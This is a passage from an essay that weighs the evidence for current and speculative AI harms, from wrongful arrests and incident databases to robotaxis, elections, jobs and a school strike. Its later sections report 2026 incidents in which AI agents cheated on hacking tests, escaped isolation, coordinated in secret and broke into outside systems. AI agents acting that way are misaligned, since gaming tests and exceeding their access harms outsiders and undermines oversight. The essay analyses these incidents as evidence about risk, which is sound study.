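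The harm to Reid, Lipps and Dillon is certain, but nobody has published the comparison a legislator would need, between the number of innocent people police arrest with face recognition and the number they would arrest without it. Older methods also produce errors. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to about 69% of the first 375 American convictions overturned by DNA evidence, according to the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. Face recognition might prevent some of those mistakes, or it might add to them if detectives show a witness the software's suggestion.

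### A famous case without machine learning

Australia's Robodebt scheme often appears in lists of harms from AI. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used it to demand repayment from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal, and heard from families who blamed it for suicides. The government had already agreed to a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

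The software did not use machine learning. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and divided it evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and lived on benefits, the software assigned them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing. It therefore produced a debt the person did not owe. Officials also expected people to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

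Robodebt is good evidence about governments that automate decisions and ignore complaints, but poor evidence about machine learning, because a clerk with a calculator could have made the same mistake, though much more slowly. Rules against careless automation would have helped its victims, but research on how models learn would not have.

### What incident databases count

To find out how common present harms are, people usually consult public lists of incidents. Volunteers submit news stories and other documents to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors decide which ones qualify. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has an automated monitor that gathers news in many languages and sorts it with language models.

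The number of recorded incidents is rising. The AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and the OECD monitor reached a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Based on the AIID's own numbering, its editors added 101 entries from August to October 2025, 108 and 109 in the next two quarters, and 148 from May to July 2026.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that raw counts like these mix up three things: how often people report harms, how much they use AI, and how often each use does harm. AIID incidents rose by 55% in 2025, while ChatGPT's weekly users nearly tripled, from 300 million to about 850 million. Those numbers could mean that AI became safer per use, or that reporters stopped covering kinds of failure that no longer seemed new. *Underwriting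 the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that publicity inflates the count and familiarity lowers it, and suggests that under-reporting is by far the larger problem.

Daniel Atherton, the AIID's editor, explains in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) that reports of faked election videos in Kosovo led him to search the country's local news for earlier cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 political entries from May to July concerned Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Some entries also covered incidents from years earlier, including a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021.

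The OECD's larger numbers are even easier to misread. Its website listed about 19,565 records in early December 2026, but these include "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm. When Mengesha and colleagues checked earlier in the year, 5,312 of 14,530 records were hazards, so more than a third described hypothetical harms. The monitor also groups articles published within four days of each other, so a story that returns to the news a month later may count as a new event.

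Mengesha and colleagues looked for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching OECD records for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (*Whose Risks Count?*, 2026) did this kind of cleaning on a large scale. They combined the OECD monitor, the AIID and a third database, screened out the hazards in the OECD's records and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Two language models did most of the coding, but one agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents. This is probably the best available total, though it includes only reported incidents.

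Many harms may go unrecorded. Before a harm appears in a database, somebody has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and pass it on. The report then has to be picked up by the database, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If only half of the remaining harms got past each of these six obstacles, one in 64 would be recorded. The real fractions are unknown, but they are surely lower for harms to some people than to others. For example, a shocking chatbot reply to an American user gets into the news, while a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a poor country probably does not.

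Harms that develop slowly are especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that dependency on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. The analysis contains no child's own account, because every record came through a journalist, lawyer, regulator or company.

Companies do little to fill these gaps. They reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected. American companies must disclose important risks to investors in their filings. The team could compare 1,901 incidents with these filings, and for half of them the company had never mentioned that type of risk. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media.

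Incident databases show that a kind of harm exists and give a minimum number of cases. They also show what reporters are noticing. Around half of recent incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) involve systems that generate images, voices or video, according to MIT's classification. A sexual image of a real classmate is a clear harm, and if a model made it, the link to the system is obvious. But Atherton's titles often include the words "purportedly" and "reportedly", because the claim that a model made the image often has to be taken on trust.

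False citations in court filings are easy to verify, so the evidence for this harm is excellent. A judge can look up a cited case and find that it does not exist, and lawyers have admitted that chatbots invented such cases. The harm is usually small, a fine for the lawyer and a delay for the client.

### Comparison with human drivers

A list of accidents cannot show whether a system is more dangerous than what it replaced. Driverless cars are the best case for studying this problem because people already keep detailed records of how often human drivers crash.

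Waymo, the robotaxi company, found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives this as 841 fewer crashes over about 271 million miles. Together, these figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. The first number is a count of actual crashes, but the second is Waymo's estimate, so the 82% is only as accurate as that estimate.

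Crash reports make it difficult to compare automated cars with human drivers. Companies have to report even minor bumps involving automated cars, while ordinary drivers often leave without reporting them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, estimates that the police never hear about half of all crashes involving human drivers, or a third of those with injuries, as ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported.

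*Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), tried to correct for differences in how crashes are reported. It examined 736 federal reports of crashes involving automated vehicles and classified only 22% as crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. After this correction, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. If the same 22% applied to Waymo alone, counting every report would have raised its rate to about 5.8, making its cars look more dangerous than human drivers.

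The independent analysis found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. The data covered about 50 million miles, mostly in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

Some doubts remain about whether Waymo's cars and human drivers drove in similar conditions. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that Waymo's cars tend to use slower roads. Half of Waymo's crashes, but only 8% of human drivers' crashes, happened where the limit was below 25 miles per hour, and slow crashes injure fewer people. The human average also includes people who were drunk or looking at their phones, which makes it an unfair test of whether Waymo drives better than a careful person. It is still the right average for predicting what happens when robotaxis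 replace the drivers now on the road.

Death rates are harder to judge. The US has a little over one crash death per 100 million miles driven, so 271 million miles of ordinary driving would involve about three. A difference of one or two could easily be due to chance.

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars prevent injuries overall. It does not show whether other driverless cars do the same, because Waymo's rivals do not have to publish how far their cars travel.

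### Elections

Nobody doubts that people use AI to make political fakes. It is much harder to show that the fakes have changed an election.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London looked at 112 national elections held from January 2023 to the spring of 2024. They found attempts to use AI to interfere in 19 of them, and no clear sign that any result had differed much from what polls predicted. Comparing results with polls could miss AI's influence, because a fake that changed people's minds before they were polled would have changed the polls too.

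Studies of individual voters are more informative. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) linked the Twitter accounts of Americans to surveys taken during the 2016 election. Few users saw posts from the Russian campaign described in the last section often, and 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. The study found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in opinions or voting. In 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues ran an experiment that replaced the recommender systems of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological feeds. After three months, the users' political attitudes had not measurably changed, though such a trial could not detect how years of using a recommender system affect a whole country.

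More recent experiments give more cause for concern. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, asked Americans to talk to a chatbot about the 2024 presidential candidates. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of typical campaign advertisements in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland the effects were around 10 points. But the volunteers had agreed to these conversations, and most voters would probably leave such a chat.

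Fakes could also do harm without changing votes, by making people distrust real evidence or leading courts to intervene. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The annulment was a serious consequence, though nobody had shown how many votes the campaign or TikTok's recommender system had changed.

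### Jobs

The strongest evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. Using records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. They compared workers within the same company, so a general downturn at certain companies could not easily explain the decline.

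Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) reached a different result in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had changed the way many of these people worked, but the researchers could rule out an average effect larger than about 1% on earnings or hours. The Budget Lab at Yale University likewise found that the mix of American occupations had not changed unusually fast in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared.

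Both results could be right, since a company that stops hiring graduates may not cut anyone's pay. The dispute is mainly about what would have happened without AI. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped recruiting, just as ChatGPT arrived. Comparing workers within one company only partly solves this problem, because a company short of money may cut its junior programmers first.

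The fall in young people's employment is well documented. AI is plausibly part of the cause, but how large a part is conjecture. The studies of this fall stop in 2025 or earlier, before companies had agents that could do a day's programming, so they can't show that the effect is still small.

### Suicides after conversations with chatbots

Several families have sued chatbot companies after a relative's suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, say that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies causing his death and says that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, which told him more than 100 times to seek help. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had grown attached to a chatbot character, so no jury decided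 what had caused his death.

The conversations in these cases are real, and some are shocking. Showing that a chatbot caused a death is harder because chatbots have so many users. About 9 people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, more than 70,000 of 850 million users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have mentioned their distress to one. OpenAI has reported that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A death that follows such a conversation therefore can't prove much until someone reads what the chatbot wrote and finds out what else was happening in the person's life.

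Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out whether the danger is growing. They estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60% to about 33%.

These estimates are very rough because they extend OpenAI's figures to every other company and take their failure rates from tests on deliberately difficult conversations. Ordinary conversations probably go wrong less often. The failure rates also count bad replies, which is very different from counting deaths. Mengesha and colleagues gave only 59% weight to their conclusion that use had grown while harm per use had fallen.

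Some users say chatbots have helped them. In a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, 3% of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These were self-reports with no comparison group, so they have the same weakness as the evidence of harm. Chatbots have given dangerous replies to vulnerable people, which is reason enough to fix them, but nobody knows whether chatbots have raised or lowered the number of suicides.

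### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school was on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US records still classified it as a military site.

The Pentagon has not released its investigation. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a series of failures described by officials who took part in the investigation. One analyst had noticed changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The military was preparing its targets with Maven, Palantir software that combines more than 150 sources of data, and work that had taken hours took minutes. Some staff relied on Maven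 too heavily, the officials said, and expected it to flag outdated information.

Others think AI was a minor factor. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reported that former military officials told Semafor humans were to blame, because people had supplied the outdated data. Palantir says it is not responsible for the data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that no available report shows an AI system independently choosing the school.

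To determine Maven's role in the school strike, investigators would have to know what the same officers would have done with the same bad record but without Maven. They might have hit the school anyway, since the error was years older than the war. Or they might not have had time to attack more than 1,000 targets in a day, and someone checking a shorter list by hand might have noticed the playground in the satellite pictures. The government had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian deaths by about 90%, and none of the remaining staff reviewed the site.

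After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and it has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. This suggests that better software might have prevented the attack, but it doesn't show that the existing software caused it. The deaths and the use of Maven are certain, but Maven's share of the responsibility is still partly conjecture and will probably remain so at least until the Pentagon publishes its report.

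### Certain harms and partly conjectural ones

The table gives a rough grade to each kind of evidence.

| Harm | Damage | Part played by a learning system | Comparison without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrests after face matches | Certain | Clear in the known cases | Clear for those people; unknown for policing as a whole |
| False citations in court | Certain, usually small | Often admitted | Clear |
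| Biased health-care score | Certain for selection; unmeasured for health | Clear | Good, from a simulation |
| Robodebt | Certain | None | Does not apply |
| Changed election results | Not shown | Clear for many fakes | Missing |
| Fewer jobs for young workers | Certain | Plausible | Disputed |
| Suicides after chatbot conversations | Certain | Conversations on record; influence disputed | Missing in most cases |
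| Minab school strike | Certain | Clear in preparing targets | Missing |

The best-documented harms mostly affect one person at a time, or one hospital's patients. Evidence for the largest harms that campaigners cite, such as damage to democracy or mass unemployment, depends on a guess about what would have happened without AI. Researchers can improve that guess, though, with existing data on votes and payrolls.

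## What happens when a predicted harm occurs

At the end of 2025, an AI agent breaking out of a test and attacking another organisation was still a hypothetical harm, as far as anyone knows. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) By the end of July 2026 it had happened, and OpenAI had admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Any list of hypothetical harms can go out of date in this way.

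People may not learn when a predicted harm first occurred until much later. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that an early version of one of its Claude models had entered another organisation's systems in January 2026. The company found out at least six months afterwards. People who called such break-ins hypothetical in June were therefore wrong, but they could not have known it.

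### The agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill on computers that the company had tried to cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Some agents got onto the internet to look for answers. They also found a way to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had intended them to work separately.

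Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code, as Avcioglu reported in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (2026). They later gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. Most of them had already got the right answers by cheating, but they kept going because they wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had found the answers.

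Futrelle reports about 1,200 agents, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages. An OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related breakdown in early July did not know about the messages. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

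Another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website on 19 June, while researching public spending on medicine. The site provides statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent had already tried and failed to get unpublished data from a different agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It read parts of the site's internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The company's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tips from the public. Government staff noticed the email about a day and a half later.

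The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called this "obviously unacceptable", while his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Both judgements seem fair. For comparison, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier Australian breaches. One in 2022 exposed data about 9.7 million customers of a health insurer, and another, disclosed in 2024, affected 12.9 million people.

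Anthropic, too, found four cases in which Claude had entered real systems during hacking tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for more cases and found nothing else as serious. The search did not cover tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the institute's 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

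The totals vary with what people count. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) says that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had documented 44 incidents when The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but some of these involved agents that faked results or acted against their users' intentions without breaking into anything.

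Most of the agents that broke into outside systems were being tested or trained, so they were not deployed in the usual sense, but they affected outsiders who had never agreed to take part. These cases do not clearly fit a division between the harms of products already in use and the imagined harms of future ones.

### Competing explanations

Futrelle thinks the incidents show that people were right to worry. He writes that someone who finds one cockroach in an apartment probably has many more, and reports of other break-ins did follow the first. He quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, as writing that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra fears that future agents will hide their tracks better and that people may not get another warning this clear. But when someone asked Timnit Gebru to debunk an account of the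 attack, she replied that she had not spent decades in research to discuss whether the Cookie Monster was real.

Two writers in Breakthrough Journal instead blame poor training and security. OpenAI had rewarded cheating it failed to notice, given the agents impossible tasks with almost unlimited computing power, and deliberately switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents then used methods human hackers have used for decades. The writers compare such tests to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype until something fails. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in models released with reasonable safeguards.

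OpenAI's investigation supports much of this. It found that complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training reinforced it. But the finding also supports the people who gave the warnings, even if the cause is ordinary, because many of them had predicted that a system rewarded for its score would find unintended ways to raise it. OpenAI recalls a program from about a decade ago that learned to steer a boat round the same targets, collecting points, instead of finishing the race.

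The economist Daron Acemoglu offers another explanation in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026). Companies keep retraining one large model to score well at coding, law, mathematics and other tasks, and he suspects that each round of retraining distorts its behaviour in other areas. He thinks the agents are more like a car with bad steering and brakes than a supercar trying to take control from its driver. He admits that nobody can be sure, because the models are so hard to understand.

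None of these writers gives a precise forecast, but their explanations lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The warnings were right | More break-ins as models improve, even with better security, and more attempts to hide them | Years of much more capable agents with few incidents |
| Poor training and security | Few incidents once companies fix both, and hardly any from released products | Serious break-ins by released models with their safeguards on |
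| Distorted training | More malfunctions as companies train one model for more tasks | Specialised models that misbehave just as often |

The evidence so far does not show which of them is right. Breakthrough Journal says that every high-profile incident happened in a setting designed to test a model's limits. The Medicare case does not quite fit that description, because the agent lacked the usual safeguards but was only supposed to look up statistics.

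In early July, OpenAI also made a partial repair by rebuilding the system that the agents had been using for their messages. An agent had set up a new message board by the end of the day the work was finished. Axios reported that independent researchers concluded that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. But OpenAI's security managers did not know about the message board when they ordered the repair, so the repair was a poor test of good security.

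METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data. This would help, because the explanations differ mainly on what caused the agents' behaviour.

### Attacks by people using agents

An agent can also do damage by following a criminal's instructions. On 24 November 2026, according to CyberScoop, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial models.

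People had been predicting this harm for years. The centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. This fits Breakthrough Journal's view that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. But it does little to help a small hospital or council that has never managed good security practice.

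A much worse version is still hypothetical. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, and his colleagues at Harvard have studied how terrorists might use AI in an attack that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the terrorists would probably use either an open model or a closed one with poor safeguards. The criminals in the British report already use open models, though for smaller crimes.

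### Whether current systems are too weak

AI systems in late 2026 are not generally weak, though some people consider catastrophe remote because they think today's systems are not capable enough to cause one. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. A computer has checked every step of the proof, which Alpöge found with Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

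Models have also become much better at the skills involved in the incidents. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two of OpenAI's models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. METR reported in November that public models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

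METR's figure is the length of task that a model completes only half the time. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that this gap between agents' capability and their reliability protects people from a sudden takeover for now. He worries more about the slower harm of rebuilding human work around AI.

Suppose a plan has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The agent's unreliability gives some protection, but if ten agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 73%. Unreliability therefore protects people only if they notice a failed attempt and prevent the next one. OpenAI's agents often got in each other's way and left thousands of readable messages, but they were active for more than two months before the company understood what they were doing.

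METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report and were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk.

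So the premise that models are too weak was probably correct in July, at least for catastrophe from Anthropic's models, but it is a poor reason to postpone work on the danger. If limited capabilities are the main protection, people lose it as models improve. METR found that the length of software tasks models can handle was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. That trend may not continue, and handling longer software tasks does not in itself bring catastrophe closer, but anyone relying on the models' weakness needs to say how long it will last.

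AI may also be speeding up its own development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A related METR report found that AI progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from the models. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check this.

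There is evidence of limits too. In October the research group Epoch AI reported that two models had failed to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. One model achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the other achieved 2%.

### Warnings that did not come true

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Sara Hooker brought up the episode when she spoke to NDTV, and asked why people were so focused on "this one future event" instead of the evidence.

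GPT-2 did no great damage, but people have since used more capable models for all three purposes. OpenAI was more wrong about which model would cause harm, and when, than about the kind of harm. Withholding GPT-2 was also a precaution, and a precaution can be sensible even if the harm never comes. Still, people who build a system can overestimate its danger.

Other predictions have failed. Many people feared that AI fakes would decide elections, but nobody has shown that one did. Dismissals of the danger also have a poor record, including Andrew Ng's remark comparing worry about it to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

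Nobody can tell who has predicted harms more accurately, because nobody has a complete list of the predictions and many are too vague to score. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, spoke of a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls this an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover. If neither happens by May 2027, that won't prove him wrong, because he said only that there was a reasonable chance. Casper's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are easier to check, though he gives no date.

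### Why the record does not settle the odds

Even a complete list of past warnings would be little help in estimating the odds of a catastrophe that has never happened. A pessimist might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% a year, and an optimist at 0.1%. About four years have passed since ChatGPT appeared, without a catastrophe. The chance of that was about 66% (0.9⁴) on the pessimist's estimate and almost 100% on the optimist's, so the evidence favours the optimist by only about 1.5 to 1.

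They are even weaker evidence if the risk is growing, since the first two or three of those years came before capable agents existed. Human extinction poses a further problem because it would leave nobody to keep records, so every record anyone ever reads will show that humanity has survived so far.

The incidents of 2026 are no more decisive. Suppose a researcher thought there was a 5% chance that AI would eventually cause a catastrophe. If she thinks such incidents had a 90% chance of happening in a world heading for catastrophe and a 60% chance in a safe one, her odds of catastrophe rise by a factor of 90/60, or 1.5, and her estimate rises from 5% to about 7%. If she thinks they had only a 10% chance in a safe world, her odds rise ninefold and her estimate rises to about 32%.

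Much of the disagreement between Futrelle and Breakthrough Journal is about how likely the break-ins would be if the technology were controllable. The break-ins are strong evidence about catastrophe if a controllable technology would hardly ever behave like this, but weak evidence if careless tests of any capable model would produce them. Nobody can measure this probability directly, because people have only one history to observe.

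Better ways of testing models would help more than a longer list of incidents. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests.

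### Harms that were once science fiction

Critics often dismiss AI takeover as science fiction, and Big Technology described AI researchers' probability estimates for extinction the same way. A forum post, *Current AI harms are also sci-fi*, argues in reply that many present harms were once science fiction too, and that raising this objection only against future harms is a double standard.

The post gives several examples. In "Thing of Beauty", a 1958 story, a man enters a machine's drawing in an art competition under a false name and wins. In 2022 an image made with the AI program Midjourney won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. In "All the Troubles of the World", also from 1958, officials put a man under house arrest because a computer has predicted a murder, and their response makes the murder more likely. The Chicago police algorithm is a rough real-life parallel. A 1953 comic in which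 robots discriminate against one another by the colour of their outer casing is a much looser example, because it has little to do with software that is biased against people.

These examples refute the argument that a harm can't happen because it has appeared in a story. They don't show that takeover is likely, since the examples were chosen from stories that came true. A commenter replied that faster-than-light spacecraft, teleportation and antigravity are also common in science fiction and are not about to arrive. The commenter thought that critics who use the phrase are usually making the more reasonable claim that there is no clear sign of the harm and no obvious way for it to happen by means people already understand.

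A better test is whether anyone can describe step by step how a harm would happen, and events can change the result. In 2026 investigators could describe how a group of agents had broken into a company. Nobody can yet describe in similar detail how agents would keep control once people had noticed them. OpenAI's agents did not keep control, because the company began stopping the tests the day its security alert went off.

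## Whether talk of future risk takes attention from present harms

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 drew far more media attention than the summer's break-ins by AI agents, a difference Narayanan and Kapoor put at "orders of magnitude" in AI as Normal Technology. This looks like what critics of doomsday talk have complained about for years, since the break-ins had already happened while extinction was still hypothetical. Joy Buolamwini, for instance, has written that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts money and lawmakers' attention away from the people already affected.

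The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk reduces the attention or resources that present harms receive. Many people have asserted or denied it, but very few have tested it.

### What would count as distraction

The hypothesis is that talk of extinction causes present harms to get less attention than they otherwise would. Suppose a newspaper runs 20 stories about AI a month, 8 of them on present harms. After a scare about extinction, it runs 60 a month, 12 of them on present harms. The share on present harms has fallen from 40% to 20%, but the number has risen by half. Neither change is enough to test the hypothesis, which depends on how many such stories the newspaper would have run without the scare. If it would have run 15, the scare reduced coverage of present harms by three stories, but if it would have run 8, the scare added four.

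"Attention" can mean public concern, news coverage, money or lawmakers' time, and the hypothesis could be true of some of these and false of others. Public concern can grow for both kinds of harm at once. Lawmakers' time is more limited, because a committee cannot hold two hearings in the same hour. News coverage and money are in between, since editors can add stories and foundations can raise their budgets, but only up to a point.

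The word "distraction" also implies that the shift in attention is a mistake. If the risk of extinction is as serious as Geoffrey Hinton thinks, moving money towards reducing it is sensible. Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, argued in 2023 that people who agreed about the size of the risks would have little to say about distraction. He is probably right, but people who disagree about the risks still have reason to find out whether attention shifts away from present harms.

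### How one worry might affect another

Most critics say that talk of future risk takes attention from present harms but don't explain how. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, is an exception. It argues that governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only some of the risks, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a single alarming subject can dominate public debate. Rules written with superintelligence in mind may then suit other problems badly. A ban on releasing models openly might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also protect large companies from competition and make models harder to inspect.

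Richards and colleagues add that giving priority to existential risk may weaken work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true." This doesn't follow from limited attention, because an official who spends the morning on biased software can't spend it on loss of control. It would also have to be true that solving present problems makes extinction less likely. Richards and colleagues believe this, but it holds for only some measures. Some people who fear extinction make the opposite complaint, that smaller problems have derailed work on the largest one.

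The rival account is that concern about one harm raises concern about others. Someone who hears that AI might escape human control may become more suspicious of AI in general, and so more willing to listen to a worker unfairly dismissed by software. Attention is limited, so something must get less of it, but that could be sport or tax policy rather than other harms from AI. Even Richards and colleagues concede that talk of a rogue superintelligence can get politicians and the public interested in AI safety, though they fear it will backfire.

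Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, seems to worry about both kinds of harm. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026) that he was mainly concerned about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the "Terminator" films and said he didn't know where AI would end up.

Warnings of extinction might also discredit other complaints about AI by association. On 14 September President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as a hoax. In a post reproduced in The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'*, he said that the people predicting the end of the world from AI, and calling data centres bad for their neighbourhoods, were the same people who had predicted it from climate change. Being grouped with people who predict extinction doesn't help a resident who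 objects to the noise of a data centre. This would be a real drawback of talking about extinction, though a different one from distraction. It may also be small, since 67% of Americans in a poll reported by the Los Angeles Times disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

### Experiments with headlines

The best test so far is about public concern. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describe three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. They recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1 in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2 that May, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3 in June. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

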